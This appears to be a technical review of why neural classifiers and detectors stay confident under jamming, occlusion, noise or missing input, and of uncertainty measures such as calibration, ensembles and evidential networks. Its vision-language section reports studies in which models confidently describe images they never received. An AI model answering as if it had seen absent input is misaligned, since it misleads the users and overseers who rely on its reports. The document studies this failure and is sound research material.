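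Hiding the object can have just as little effect on a detector's confidence. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested Grounding DINO, which searches for objects named in text, in simulated scenes of cluttered objects for a robot to handle. As the share of scenes with a visible target fell from 52% to 16%, mean confidence rose from 0.48 to 0.51. Cream cheese scored 0.60 despite being visible in none of its scenes, while ketchup scored 0.39 despite being visible in 88% of its scenes. Confidence varied with the type of object and hardly changed with how much of it the camera could record.

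### What happens when the input is scaled up

The best-known theoretical result on overconfidence concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. There are only finitely many on-off patterns, so they divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of class $k$ is

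$$z_k = v_k^{\mathsf T} x + a_k .$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Since the regions are convex, the line cannot return to a region it has left, and after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. From there on, the gap between two classes is

$$g(\alpha) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)^{\mathsf T} x + (a_1 - a_2).$$

The first term grows without limit unless it is exactly zero, so the confidence tends to one. This result, a theorem of Hein and colleagues, holds for almost any input, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients $v_k$ in the final region.

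In the two-class example, suppose the constant terms cancel and the gap is 2. Making the input five times as strong raises the gap to 10 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.99995, although the input contains no new information. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every logit by a constant, only increases the input strength needed to reach that confidence. With a constant of 5, the input has to be 25 times as strong as the original. By contrast, Hein and colleagues note that networks whose scores depend on distance from the training examples return nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

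The argument also applies to a jammer, which adds noise to the echo rather than scaling it. Suppose the jammer adds $\alpha n$ to the echo $x$, where $n$ is a fixed noise pattern. For large $\alpha$, the gap grows as $\alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)^{\mathsf T} n$, and the echo contributes only a constant. With enough power, the noise pattern alone determines the class, and the confidence still tends to one. A different noise pattern may produce a different class with equally high confidence.

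Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so nobody can scale an image up indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly apply to real inputs. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit protects against overconfidence. They scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the digit network and between 8 and 28 for the three others. They then clipped the images back to the valid range, and at least 98.7% of them still produced a confidence above 95%. At the CIFAR-10 network's factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so these images partly resemble the output of a camera saturated by a laser.

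If the software normalises each input by dividing it by its own peak or spread, $x$ and $\alpha x$ become the same input, so signal strength cannot change the confidence. This removes the problem in the theorem, but it also discards the signal level, which a conventional receiver can use as a warning. For example, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, stretched the contrast of each radar image between its own 1st and 99th percentiles. After such a step, an image of only faint receiver noise covers the same brightness range as an image of a tank. The network's confidence on the noise image then depends on what it learned about textures, which the theorem does not cover.

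### A radar classifier in a new scene

The standard measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a network's answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the differences by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\,\bigr|$$

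Suppose a network gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05, and the ECE is their average, 0.175. A network can have an ECE of zero and still not be useful. For example, a classifier that is right 59% of the time and reports 59% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence values don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

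In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to car radar at Bosch. They mounted a radar on a test vehicle's front bumper and drove through two static scenes with seven kinds of objects: cars, construction barriers, motorbikes, baby carriages, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. They trained the network on about 192,000 samples from the first scene, then tested it on separate drives through that scene and on the second scene, which had a different layout, different driving patterns and some different cars, bicycles and people. They trained ten copies from different starting values and averaged the results.

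The network was right 81.7% of the time in the familiar scene and 59.4% in the new one. Its mean confidence on wrong answers was 0.82 in the familiar scene and 0.85 in the new one, a difference well within the spread between the ten copies. The ECE rose from 0.117 to 0.307. If the network was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, as the reliability diagrams suggest, the accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence fell only from about 0.93 to 0.90, or about 3 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 22.

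Patel and colleagues also corrupted the radar data artificially at three levels of severity. Accuracy fell to 75.9%, 51.3% and 37.3%, while confidence barely fell. Even at the worst level, the network beat the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes, so it was still getting some information from the data, but nearly two thirds of its answers were wrong. The network was also very confident when it classified five objects from outside the seven classes, including sandbags and concrete blocks, for which no available answer was correct.

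The team then tried recalibration, which adjusts the confidence after training without changing the network. Besides temperature scaling, they tested I-Max, which assigns corrected values to confidence bins, and a Gaussian process, which fits a more flexible correction.

| Method | ECE, familiar scene | Confidence when wrong, familiar scene | ECE, new scene | Confidence when wrong, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
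| None | 0.117 | 0.82 | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.70 | 0.224 | 0.74 |
| I-Max | 0.011 | 0.61 | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.59 | 0.134 | 0.62 |

Without retraining, the Gaussian process removed 84% of the calibration error in the familiar scene and 56% in the new one, though Patel and colleagues considered it too slow for real-time systems and preferred I-Max for those. But the remaining error in the new scene, 0.134, was larger than the error in the familiar scene before any correction. The methods had learned their corrections from the familiar scene, so the corrections did not account for how much harder the new one was. Accuracy did not improve either, and about four answers in ten remained wrong, at a mean confidence of 0.62.

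These results are from 2021 and apply to a small network with three convolutional layers. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions do not accurately simulate real ones, and they did not test deliberate jamming. The study is good evidence that a radar classifier can fail in this way, but weaker evidence of how often current classifiers do.

### When the network recognises the background

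A network can also be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the target. Shaya tested this on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. On complete images, ConvNeXt, a modern image network, identified 99.1% of the vehicles. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing.

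Researchers have known about this weakness of MSTAR for two decades. ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, was designed to avoid it with radar images of 40 civilian vehicles in several kinds of terrain. Shaya got 63.3% accuracy on it with the vehicle removed, against 2.5% for guessing. When the test images came from terrain that was absent from training, accuracy on complete images dropped to 22.8%. A network trained and tested on the vehicle alone reached 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background was lowering accuracy.

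Pre-training on more radar data did not help. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, was at most slightly better than ConvNeXt on complete images but scored 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was missing, apparently because it relied more on the background.

Interference or an obstruction can hide the vehicle but leave the surrounding terrain visible, as a laser spot might do to part of a camera image. Broadband noise would usually cover both. If the terrain is visible, the network can still produce a large gap because the background suggests a class. It may even identify the vehicle correctly in familiar terrain, but in new terrain it would more likely be wrong. The network could label an empty patch of ground as a vehicle for the same reason.

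Shaya's 73.3% overstates how well this would work for a deployed network, because Shaya retrained the network on images without vehicles. The paper cites a more direct test by Belloni and colleagues, who hid the target from a classifier trained on complete images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. The classifier had no class for a missing vehicle.

Gaps in the training data can also make a wrong answer more likely. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images taken at a downward angle of 15° and tested them on images taken at 60°. With no 60° training images for any vehicle, the networks identified 22.4% correctly. Shaya then added 60° training images for 30 of the 40 vehicles. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the networks assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten to one of the 30, compared with 75% for random choice. The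 networks had learned to associate the steep angle with those 30 classes. Shaya describes such errors as confident, but the experiment recorded which class the network chose, not how high its score was.

### Detectors mostly lose the object

Tests of recent object detectors gave different results from Bosch's. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For YOLOv8n, a small and fast detector, average precision (the usual accuracy measure for detectors) fell by 57.5% at night, but calibration error also fell slightly, from 0.016 in clear weather to 0.014 at night.

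This is less reassuring than it looks because a detector's calibration error covers only the objects it reports, so a missed bus does not count. At night, YOLOv8n found about 5 of the 57 buses. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit uncertainty for areas where they report nothing, yet a vehicle needs to know about those areas to plan a path.

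Two other detectors in the same test were poorly calibrated. The calibration error of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and that of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. DETR's average precision was already low in clear weather, at 0.28 against 0.68 for the best detector. The training settings may have suited it badly, so its figures are poor evidence about transformers in general.

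In fog tests, drone detectors' errors were also mainly missed targets. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found relatively few high-confidence false alarms, even when the detectors could no longer find the drone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), an ordinary detector made no confident correct detections from about the fourth fog level onwards, and the share of its detections that were false rose with the fog. These results are compatible, because that share grows as correct detections disappear, even if the number of false ones stays small.

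The difference probably comes from training. Most of the places a detector examines in each training image contain no object, so it learns to return low scores when nothing is there. A classifier trained only on images of its known classes has no such examples to learn from. Adding a classifier after the detector can therefore bring the problem back, because the classifier must assign one of its known classes to whatever the detector passes on.

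Recalibration has the same limit for detectors as for the Bosch classifier. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### Vision-language models with a blank image or none

Vision-language models are not limited to a fixed list of classes and can write "the image is blank", but many describe an image even when there is none. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so for 90% to 100% of the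 questions. If an upload fails in a medical system, the model could give a detailed diagnosis of a scan it never received.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the training loss. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference between their average losses is

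$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses}} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question mostly gives the answer away, this quantity is small, and training barely favours the model that uses the image. Training data also lack blank and mismatched images, so the loss says nothing about how to respond to them.

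Their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, support the second point. They counted how often the model answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question. The rate was 45% before any extra training, and further training on valid images alone raised it to 96%. Adding blank images to the training cut the rate on blank images to zero but left it at 92% on wrong ones. Training on valid, blank and wrong images lowered the overall rate to 6%, but it also raised the share of valid images the model declined from 2% to 22%. Their automatic judge tends to overcount unsupported answers, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

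As with the damaged photographs, the information missing from the output is present inside the network. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tested nine open models on black images. In every model, a linear test on the inner layers told black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. Yet the share of questions for which the models made up an answer ranged from 1% to 99%.

Larger models do not reliably behave better. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Ahmed and colleagues found a drop in unsupported answers from 45% to 28%. Hong and Quan's figures for the same two models fell from 46% to 40% on black images and from 68% to 9% on noise. But in the Llama 3.2 family, the rate on black images rose from 46% to 76% between 11 and 90 billion parameters. (Hong and Quan conclude that scale makes matters worse in both families, because they focus on a narrower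 category: made-up answers in cases where the black image measurably changed the model's output. That category did grow for Qwen2.5-VL.)

The model's generation mattered more. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters made up answers to 5% of the questions about black images, far fewer than its much larger predecessor. Hong and Quan suspect a change in the later stages of training but could not isolate it. However, Asadi and colleagues found higher rates of made-up answers in the newest versions of some models. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the 119-billion-parameter Mistral Small 4 kept 86% of its correct answers when it received no X-ray. Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, declined every question about whether a finding was present. It declined almost twice as often when shown a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray as when shown noise.

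A model's good result on one test may not carry over to another. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters refused or pointed out the problem in 98% of Hong and Quan's cases with a black image. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), the same model received no image and refused none of 1,300 questions. Gemma 4 refused nearly all the questions about spatial relations in that test, but only 21 of the 700 that asked it to count objects. When *Seeing without Looking* (2026) included "unknown" as an answer option, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose it 81% of the time under heavy noise but never when the image was missing. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, an instruction to answer directly raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 90%.

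A model that has to choose an action may have no way to decline. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) covers models that pick driving actions from camera images. For SmolVLM, a small model, replacing the road with a grey rectangle left the action unchanged on 90% of frames. Five larger models kept the same action on at most 40% of frames. For four of them, this shows that the image affected the choice. The fifth, Kimi K3, gave conflicting answers to identical images 79% of the time, so its changes of action are weak evidence that the grey rectangle had an effect. Even when a model's action changes, the new driving action gives no warning that the road is missing from the image.

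## The case for a network that reports its own uncertainty

A jamming detector can measure how much interference reaches a sensor, but that measurement does not show whether a particular answer is wrong. Suppose a laser saturates the left third of a camera image. If the only vehicle is on the right, a network can still classify it correctly, but an alarm that counts saturated pixels would reject the answer. The pixel count is the same if the vehicle is on the left, where the network's answer is worthless. The two cases differ in the features that produced the answer, which exist only inside the network, so a score computed from those features is the most specific alarm available.

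A network's uncertainty score comes with every output, needs no second sensor, and doesn't require a list of possible kinds of interference in advance. Later processing stages can also use it directly. A Kalman filter's innovation test needs an expected spread for each measurement, but a CFAR detector supplies only a point with no spread. In *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, Kulkarni and Reddy (2026) trained networks that output both a direction and its spread, so a tracker can give less weight to uncertain detections.

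Hong and Quan's tests with black images showed that the inner layers contain at least some of the information needed to report uncertainty, so the task is to get that information into the output.

### Noisy data and missing training

In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data that keeps the measurement from determining the answer, so more training would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training, and more examples could reduce it.

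With several networks, engineers can estimate the two separately. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1.58 bits when three classes share it equally. If $M$ networks return $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same input and their average is $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D .$$

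The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks and represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, $D$, measures how much the networks disagree and represents the epistemic part.

Noise jamming removes information, so in principle it should raise aleatoric uncertainty. But a network reports this only if its training included noisy echoes with no clear answer. Networks trained only on clean echoes give largely accidental answers to a jammed one, and the best hope is that the networks disagree. The same jammed echo can therefore raise either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, depending on the training. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division between the two is a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

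An alarm that responds only to disagreement between networks would stop detecting noise once every network had learned to respond to noise with equal probabilities. Total entropy is the safer trigger because it would still be high in that case. Spoofing may not raise either disagreement or total entropy, because a false echo can be clear and closely resemble the training data.

### Scores from a single pass

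Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ on held-out examples so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. At run time, the correction adds one division per class and never changes the top class. With $T = 2$, confidence for the truck picture with scores of 4, 1 and 0 drops from 94% to 74%. Confidence for the noise image with scores of −3, −6 and −7 also drops from 94% to 74%, so the correction doesn't help distinguish the two. The correction also depends on where the held-out examples come from. In the Bosch radar tests, recalibration in one scene left the network overconfident in the next.

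A system's calibration error can fall without the system getting better. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied temperature scaling to the detector in a thermal-camera drone tracker. The best-fitting temperature was 200, the limit of the search, which pushed every confidence to about 0.5. The detector's calibration error fell from 0.866 to 0.394, but every decision to switch between tracker and detector stayed the same.

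The simplest alarm is a threshold on the largest softmax probability. It costs nothing, but softmax discards the overall level of the scores. The energy score keeps it:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The truck picture has an energy of −4.07 and the noise image has an energy of +2.93, so a threshold at zero separates them even though their softmax probabilities are identical. This works as long as noise produces low scores. However, Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's scores eventually grow in proportion to the strength of its input. If even one class's score grows upwards, the energy falls without limit as the noise gets stronger, and strong enough noise is rated as more familiar than any truck picture.

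Other scores compare the input with the training data directly. Let $h$ be the vector of features just before the network's last layer, $\mu_c$ the average of these features for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance within a class. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

This is the tracker's innovation test, with a class average in place of the predicted position. It assumes that each class forms a single cluster and that all the clusters have roughly the same shape. Nearest-neighbour scores drop this assumption and measure the distance from $h$ to the closest stored training examples, or to the $k$-th closest.

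Nearest-neighbour scores need far more memory than the Mahalanobis score. With 512 features, the Mahalanobis score needs a matrix of about 262,000 numbers and one average per class. For a training set the size of Bosch's, with 192,000 samples, a nearest-neighbour score needs 98 million numbers, or nearly 400 megabytes, and has to search them for every input. Designers can store only a subset, but this makes the score somewhat less accurate.

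Both scores fail if the network maps a spoiled image close to a class average, which can happen because it has learned to ignore blur and lighting. One remedy is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It limits how much each layer can distort distances, so that unusual inputs stay far from the training data, and its final layer's uncertainty grows with that distance. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP matches an ensemble at recognising out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, with little more computation than one pass. They also cite evidence that such scores are sensitive to architecture and training.

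*JointHRRP-Net* is one of the few tests of feature-based rejection that included jamming. It used simulated radar profiles of aircraft under several kinds of jamming at once. OpenMax, which uses distances from class averages to estimate the probability of an unknown class, accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and separated unknown aircraft from known ones with an AUROC of 0.905. OpenMax's task was to recognise unfamiliar aircraft through jamming, and the test did not measure whether it could recognise an echo that jamming had made unreadable.

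All of these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction can set one with a guaranteed error rate, as long as the data in use resemble the calibration data.

### A network that counts evidence

Evidential networks can separate an ambiguous picture from a missing one, which softmax cannot do. Instead of probabilities, the last layer outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_i$ for each of $K$ classes, from which the software computes

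$$\alpha_i = e_i + 1, \qquad S = \sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The $\alpha_i$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. $u$, called vacuity, is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

With the classes truck, bus and tank again, evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives a probability of 0.93 for truck and a vacuity of 0.1. Evidence of 9, 9 and 9 gives one third for each class, also with a vacuity of 0.1, because the picture is informative but ambiguous. With no evidence for any class, the probabilities are again one third each, but the vacuity is 1. A single network computes both the probabilities and the vacuity in one pass, which suits a drone or a missile with little computing power.

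The formulas do not ensure that a jammed image yields little evidence. The training loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others, but an ordinary training set contains no images for which the network should produce no evidence. Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence on inputs far from the training data as a known weakness of the basic method. A variant called prior networks adds OOD examples to the training, so it depends on how well those examples represent later inputs. Another variant, posterior networks, estimates how densely the training data fill each part of the feature space and needs no OOD examples.

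### Asking several networks

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks that engineers train separately from different random starting values. Its answer is the average,

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x).$$

Ensembles commonly have five members, which require five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. Running the members in parallel saves time but not energy. In the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review, ensembles give the best uncertainty estimates overall, although their advantage shrinks once each member is properly calibrated.

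Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. On each pass, the software switches off a random selection of units, $z_t$, and it averages the results of $T$ passes:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x, W, z_t)$$

All passes use the same trained weights $W$, so memory use does not grow, but the computation takes $T$ times as long. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) uses high variance between passes as a sign that a landmine classification is uncertain. The passes are all variations on one solution, so they tend to agree too much on unfamiliar inputs.

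Suppose three networks classify a jammed picture of a truck. Whenever a network gives one class 94%, it gives the other two 3% each.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Total entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members disagree | truck, 94% | bus, 94% | tank, 94% | 33% for each class | 1.58 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Members are all uncertain | 33% each | 33% each | 33% each | 33% for each class | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
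| Members share an error | tank, 94% | tank, 94% | tank, 94% | tank, 94% | 0.39 bits | 0 bits |

The ensemble gives a clear warning when its three members confidently disagree, even though two of them are wrong. But if they all make the same error, it returns "tank" with 94% confidence, the same output it would give for a real tank, and uses three times as much computation as a single network that would have made the same mistake.

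### Radar with error bars

Kulkarni and Reddy compared an ensemble of three networks with an evidential network on simulated 77 GHz car radar. Each network received a small block of radar data and estimated how many vehicles it contained (zero, one or two) and their directions. The ensemble members counted correctly in 92.0% to 93.1% of cases and the evidential network in 91.0%. For single vehicles, the ensemble's direction estimate was within 5 degrees of the truth 87% of the time, against 68% for the evidential network. For pairs of vehicles, the ensemble achieved this 80% of the time and the evidential network 74%.

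A large spread in the ensemble's estimates could serve as an alarm. In one sample with no vehicle, the ensemble still produced two directions, but with spreads of 44 and 22 degrees, compared with less than 5 degrees for the vehicle in another sample.

Kulkarni and Reddy then moved the vehicles beyond the training range, added noise and distortion, and replaced 4 or 8 of the 16 antenna channels with noise. On the hardest samples, the ensemble's spread rose from its normal 4–10 degrees to as much as 80. The evidential network was better than the ensemble at separating the degraded samples from the milder ones, with an AUROC of 0.974–0.991 against 0.941–0.959. But the score behind these figures adds the actual direction error to the predicted spread. A radar on the road could not compute this score because it lacks the true direction, so the figures overstate how well the spread alone would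 separate the samples.

The study tested noise and missing channels, which are milder than deliberate jamming, but it did not test jamming. Its design may also be vulnerable to it. The software scales the stated precision of each direction by a measure of signal strength, which can halve or double the stated precision. If a jammer's power counted towards that measure, the software would report greater precision as the jamming grew stronger.

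Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *RaUF*, trained a network to estimate the position of each radar reflection and the shape of its likely error. Radar measures range much better than angle, so the error forms a long, thin crescent. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplied the true positions. In one dimension, with an error $\varepsilon$ and a stated spread $\sigma$, the training loss is

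$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2 .$$

If the position is off by 2 metres and the network predicts a spread of 0.5 metres, the loss is 14.6. For the same error, the loss is 2.4 if the predicted spread is 2 metres and 4.6 if it is 10 metres. The loss is lowest when the predicted spread equals the typical error, so the network learns to estimate its own precision from examples without any labels for uncertainty.

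Training in this way also improved the positions. For the higher-resolution radar of the two in a public data set, it cut the average mismatch with the lidar points by 37%. When Wang and colleagues used the learned spreads to align radar scans, the error in the estimated movement was 0.42 metres, compared with 0.54 metres for a standard method that derives the spreads from the points themselves. They describe the uncertainty as well calibrated, but their tables never compare the predicted spreads with the actual errors. The recordings contain clutter and false reflections from walls, but no jamming. The loss does not train the network to predict a wide spread under a kind of interference that is missing from the training data.

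### Classifiers that recognise jamming

*A Hybrid Approach to Reliable Jamming Identification in UAV Communications* (Farkhari, Viana and colleagues, 2024) simulates a drone that keeps a 5G link to a base station while up to four attackers jam the signal. A network uses 300 successive readings of signal strength and signal quality to detect an attack. The software runs the network on four versions of each sample, the original and three with one or both series of readings reversed in time, and rejects the sample if the probabilities fall between 0.02 and 0.98.

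Without rejection, the network was right 90.98% of the time. With the least strict way of combining the four versions, it rejected about 32.5% of the samples and was right on 99.39% of the rest. The share of all inputs on which a wrong answer got through thus fell from 9% to about 0.4%, but the system rejected correct answers on roughly 24% of all inputs. A stricter rule, which first averages the four versions, let wrong answers through on about 0.03% of all inputs and rejected correct ones on about 35%.

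These are good results for such a simple method, and they show that a network's confidence can help identify its errors. But the task was to recognise jamming, so the jammer supplied the signal the network had to detect instead of hiding it. The training and test data also came from the same simulator.

Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Generalization in Orchestrating GNSS Interference Monitoring Stations Through Pseudo-Labeling*, studied satellite-navigation jammers along highways. They estimated uncertainty with an ensemble and Monte Carlo passes, and used it to decide which recordings the software could label by itself. This reduced the share that people had to label to less than 5%. They did not test the uncertainty as an alarm.

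### When noise reaches every sensor

Golovchits and colleagues tested evidential networks on a drone detector that combines a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver. They added noise to the video and sound but left the radio data clean. On 1,320 quarter-second segments, evidential outputs with simple averaging were right 97.2% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the best conventional combination. The segments came from only 33 recordings, so the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 11 percentage points.

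The method's special feature, a measure of missing evidence called vacuity, contributed little. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.88, while ordinary entropy reached 0.94.

The researchers then added noise to all three sensors. Accuracy fell to about 64%, the same as answering "drone" every time, and the network gave that answer for more than 99% of the segments. Its calibration error was 0.33. With two classes and that accuracy, this suggests that its average confidence was about 97%, even though about 36% of its answers were wrong. The noise was artificial, but the test resembles jamming every sensor at once.

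The rule for combining the sensors may have contributed. Evidential systems often use the Dempster-Shafer rule, which multiplies the uncertainties of two sensors and divides by $1 - C$, where $C$ measures their conflict:

$$u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{1 - C}$$

Suppose each of three noisy sensors assigns 0.3 to "drone", 0.1 to "no drone" and 0.6 to uncertainty. The combination rule raises "drone" to 0.60 and cuts uncertainty to 0.25. That is reasonable if the sensors err independently, because three weak signals that agree are stronger evidence than one. But if interference or a tendency learned in training pushes all three towards "drone", the rule makes their shared bias look like certainty. Simple averaging also chose "drone" on nearly every segment, though its calibration error was less than half that of the rule.

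### Do the members fail together?

In camera tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object detectors sometimes disagreed in useful ways and sometimes made the same errors. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five detectors of different designs on images from a car approaching a stop sign. Most of the tests used a driving simulator, with 972 combinations of weather and obstructions and another 1,056 that included more severe ones. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed 25.55 metres to stop, and the researchers required an average score of at least 0.75 before the car came that close to the sign.

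Sun glare on a sign with altered colours and texture made the detectors' scores differ widely along most of the approach. Their average score was about 0.65 at 40 metres, 0.40 at the stopping distance, 0.82 at 20 metres and 0.40 again at 17 metres. A car could have slowed down in response to the spread between detectors.

With the altered sign in clear weather, the average fell to about 0.15 at 32 metres and the spread narrowed, because the detectors all rated a sign as unlikely. In heavy fog and low light, the average at the stopping distance was 0.02. Five scores with that average cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.04, so the scores differed very little at the point where the car had to brake, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the spread as wide for most of that approach.

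Two tests with a real car gave similarly mixed results. In both, a pedestrian partly hid the sign and a human driver stayed in control. At 10 miles per hour, the five detectors' average score dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, and their disagreement rose sharply. At 25 miles per hour, all five missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres, and the standard deviation of their scores stayed close to zero. None of these tests included jamming.

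The usual explanation for shared errors is shared training, and all five detectors had learned from the same photo collection, MS COCO. Ensemble members can be even more alike when they share more than data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a computationally light type of ensemble whose members share most of their weights, and found that it closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and recognition of OOD inputs. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that members tend to reach similar solutions when fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, which is now a normal way to build a classifier.

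Even training networks separately does not guarantee that their outputs will differ when they are wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of networks that process data from connected points. The networks in an ensemble had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their outputs still agreed on shifted data, where their errors grew.

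These cases are arguably unfavourable to ensembles. Image classifiers trained from scratch usually reach different solutions, which is why ensembles perform well in benchmarks. This is a fair defence of ensembles in general, but it offers little reassurance about the stop sign, which five separately trained detectors of different designs all missed.

Engineers can also make the members of an ensemble differ more, by penalising them for agreeing outside the training data or by training them on different data. This should help when the errors arise by chance during training. It helps less when the sensor has not recorded the object, because every member is then missing the same information.

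Adding jammed examples to the training data is more promising. If the ensemble's members learn to return equal probabilities for an unreadable input, the alarm no longer depends on their making different mistakes. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier to do this with noise images, but its confidence on unfamiliar objects hardly changed. This limit matters because an opponent can choose a form of jamming that the training did not cover.

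Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating agreement on a low score as a warning. That would have caught the missed sign at 25 miles per hour, but an empty road also produces five low scores. To tell the two cases apart, the car would need other evidence of a sign, such as a map or an earlier detection.

When all the members of an ensemble confidently give the same wrong answer, the error is even harder to detect, because no calculation on their outputs can distinguish it from a correct answer. A feature-distance score might, if the network's features for the jammed input still lie far from those of the training data. Researchers disagree about whether that distance predicts errors well.

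## The case for an alarm outside the network

A count of saturated pixels can reveal a problem that every network in an ensemble has missed, because glare raises the count regardless of what the networks have learned to ignore. Dependability engineers, who design systems to stay safe when parts fail, therefore want a monitor that uses evidence from outside the network's features. They also want it to be simple enough to verify.

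The best argument for an alarm outside the network comes from nuclear power. Sizewell B, a British power station, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no mistakes, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and does much less. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out what engineers can claim about the reliability of such a pair.

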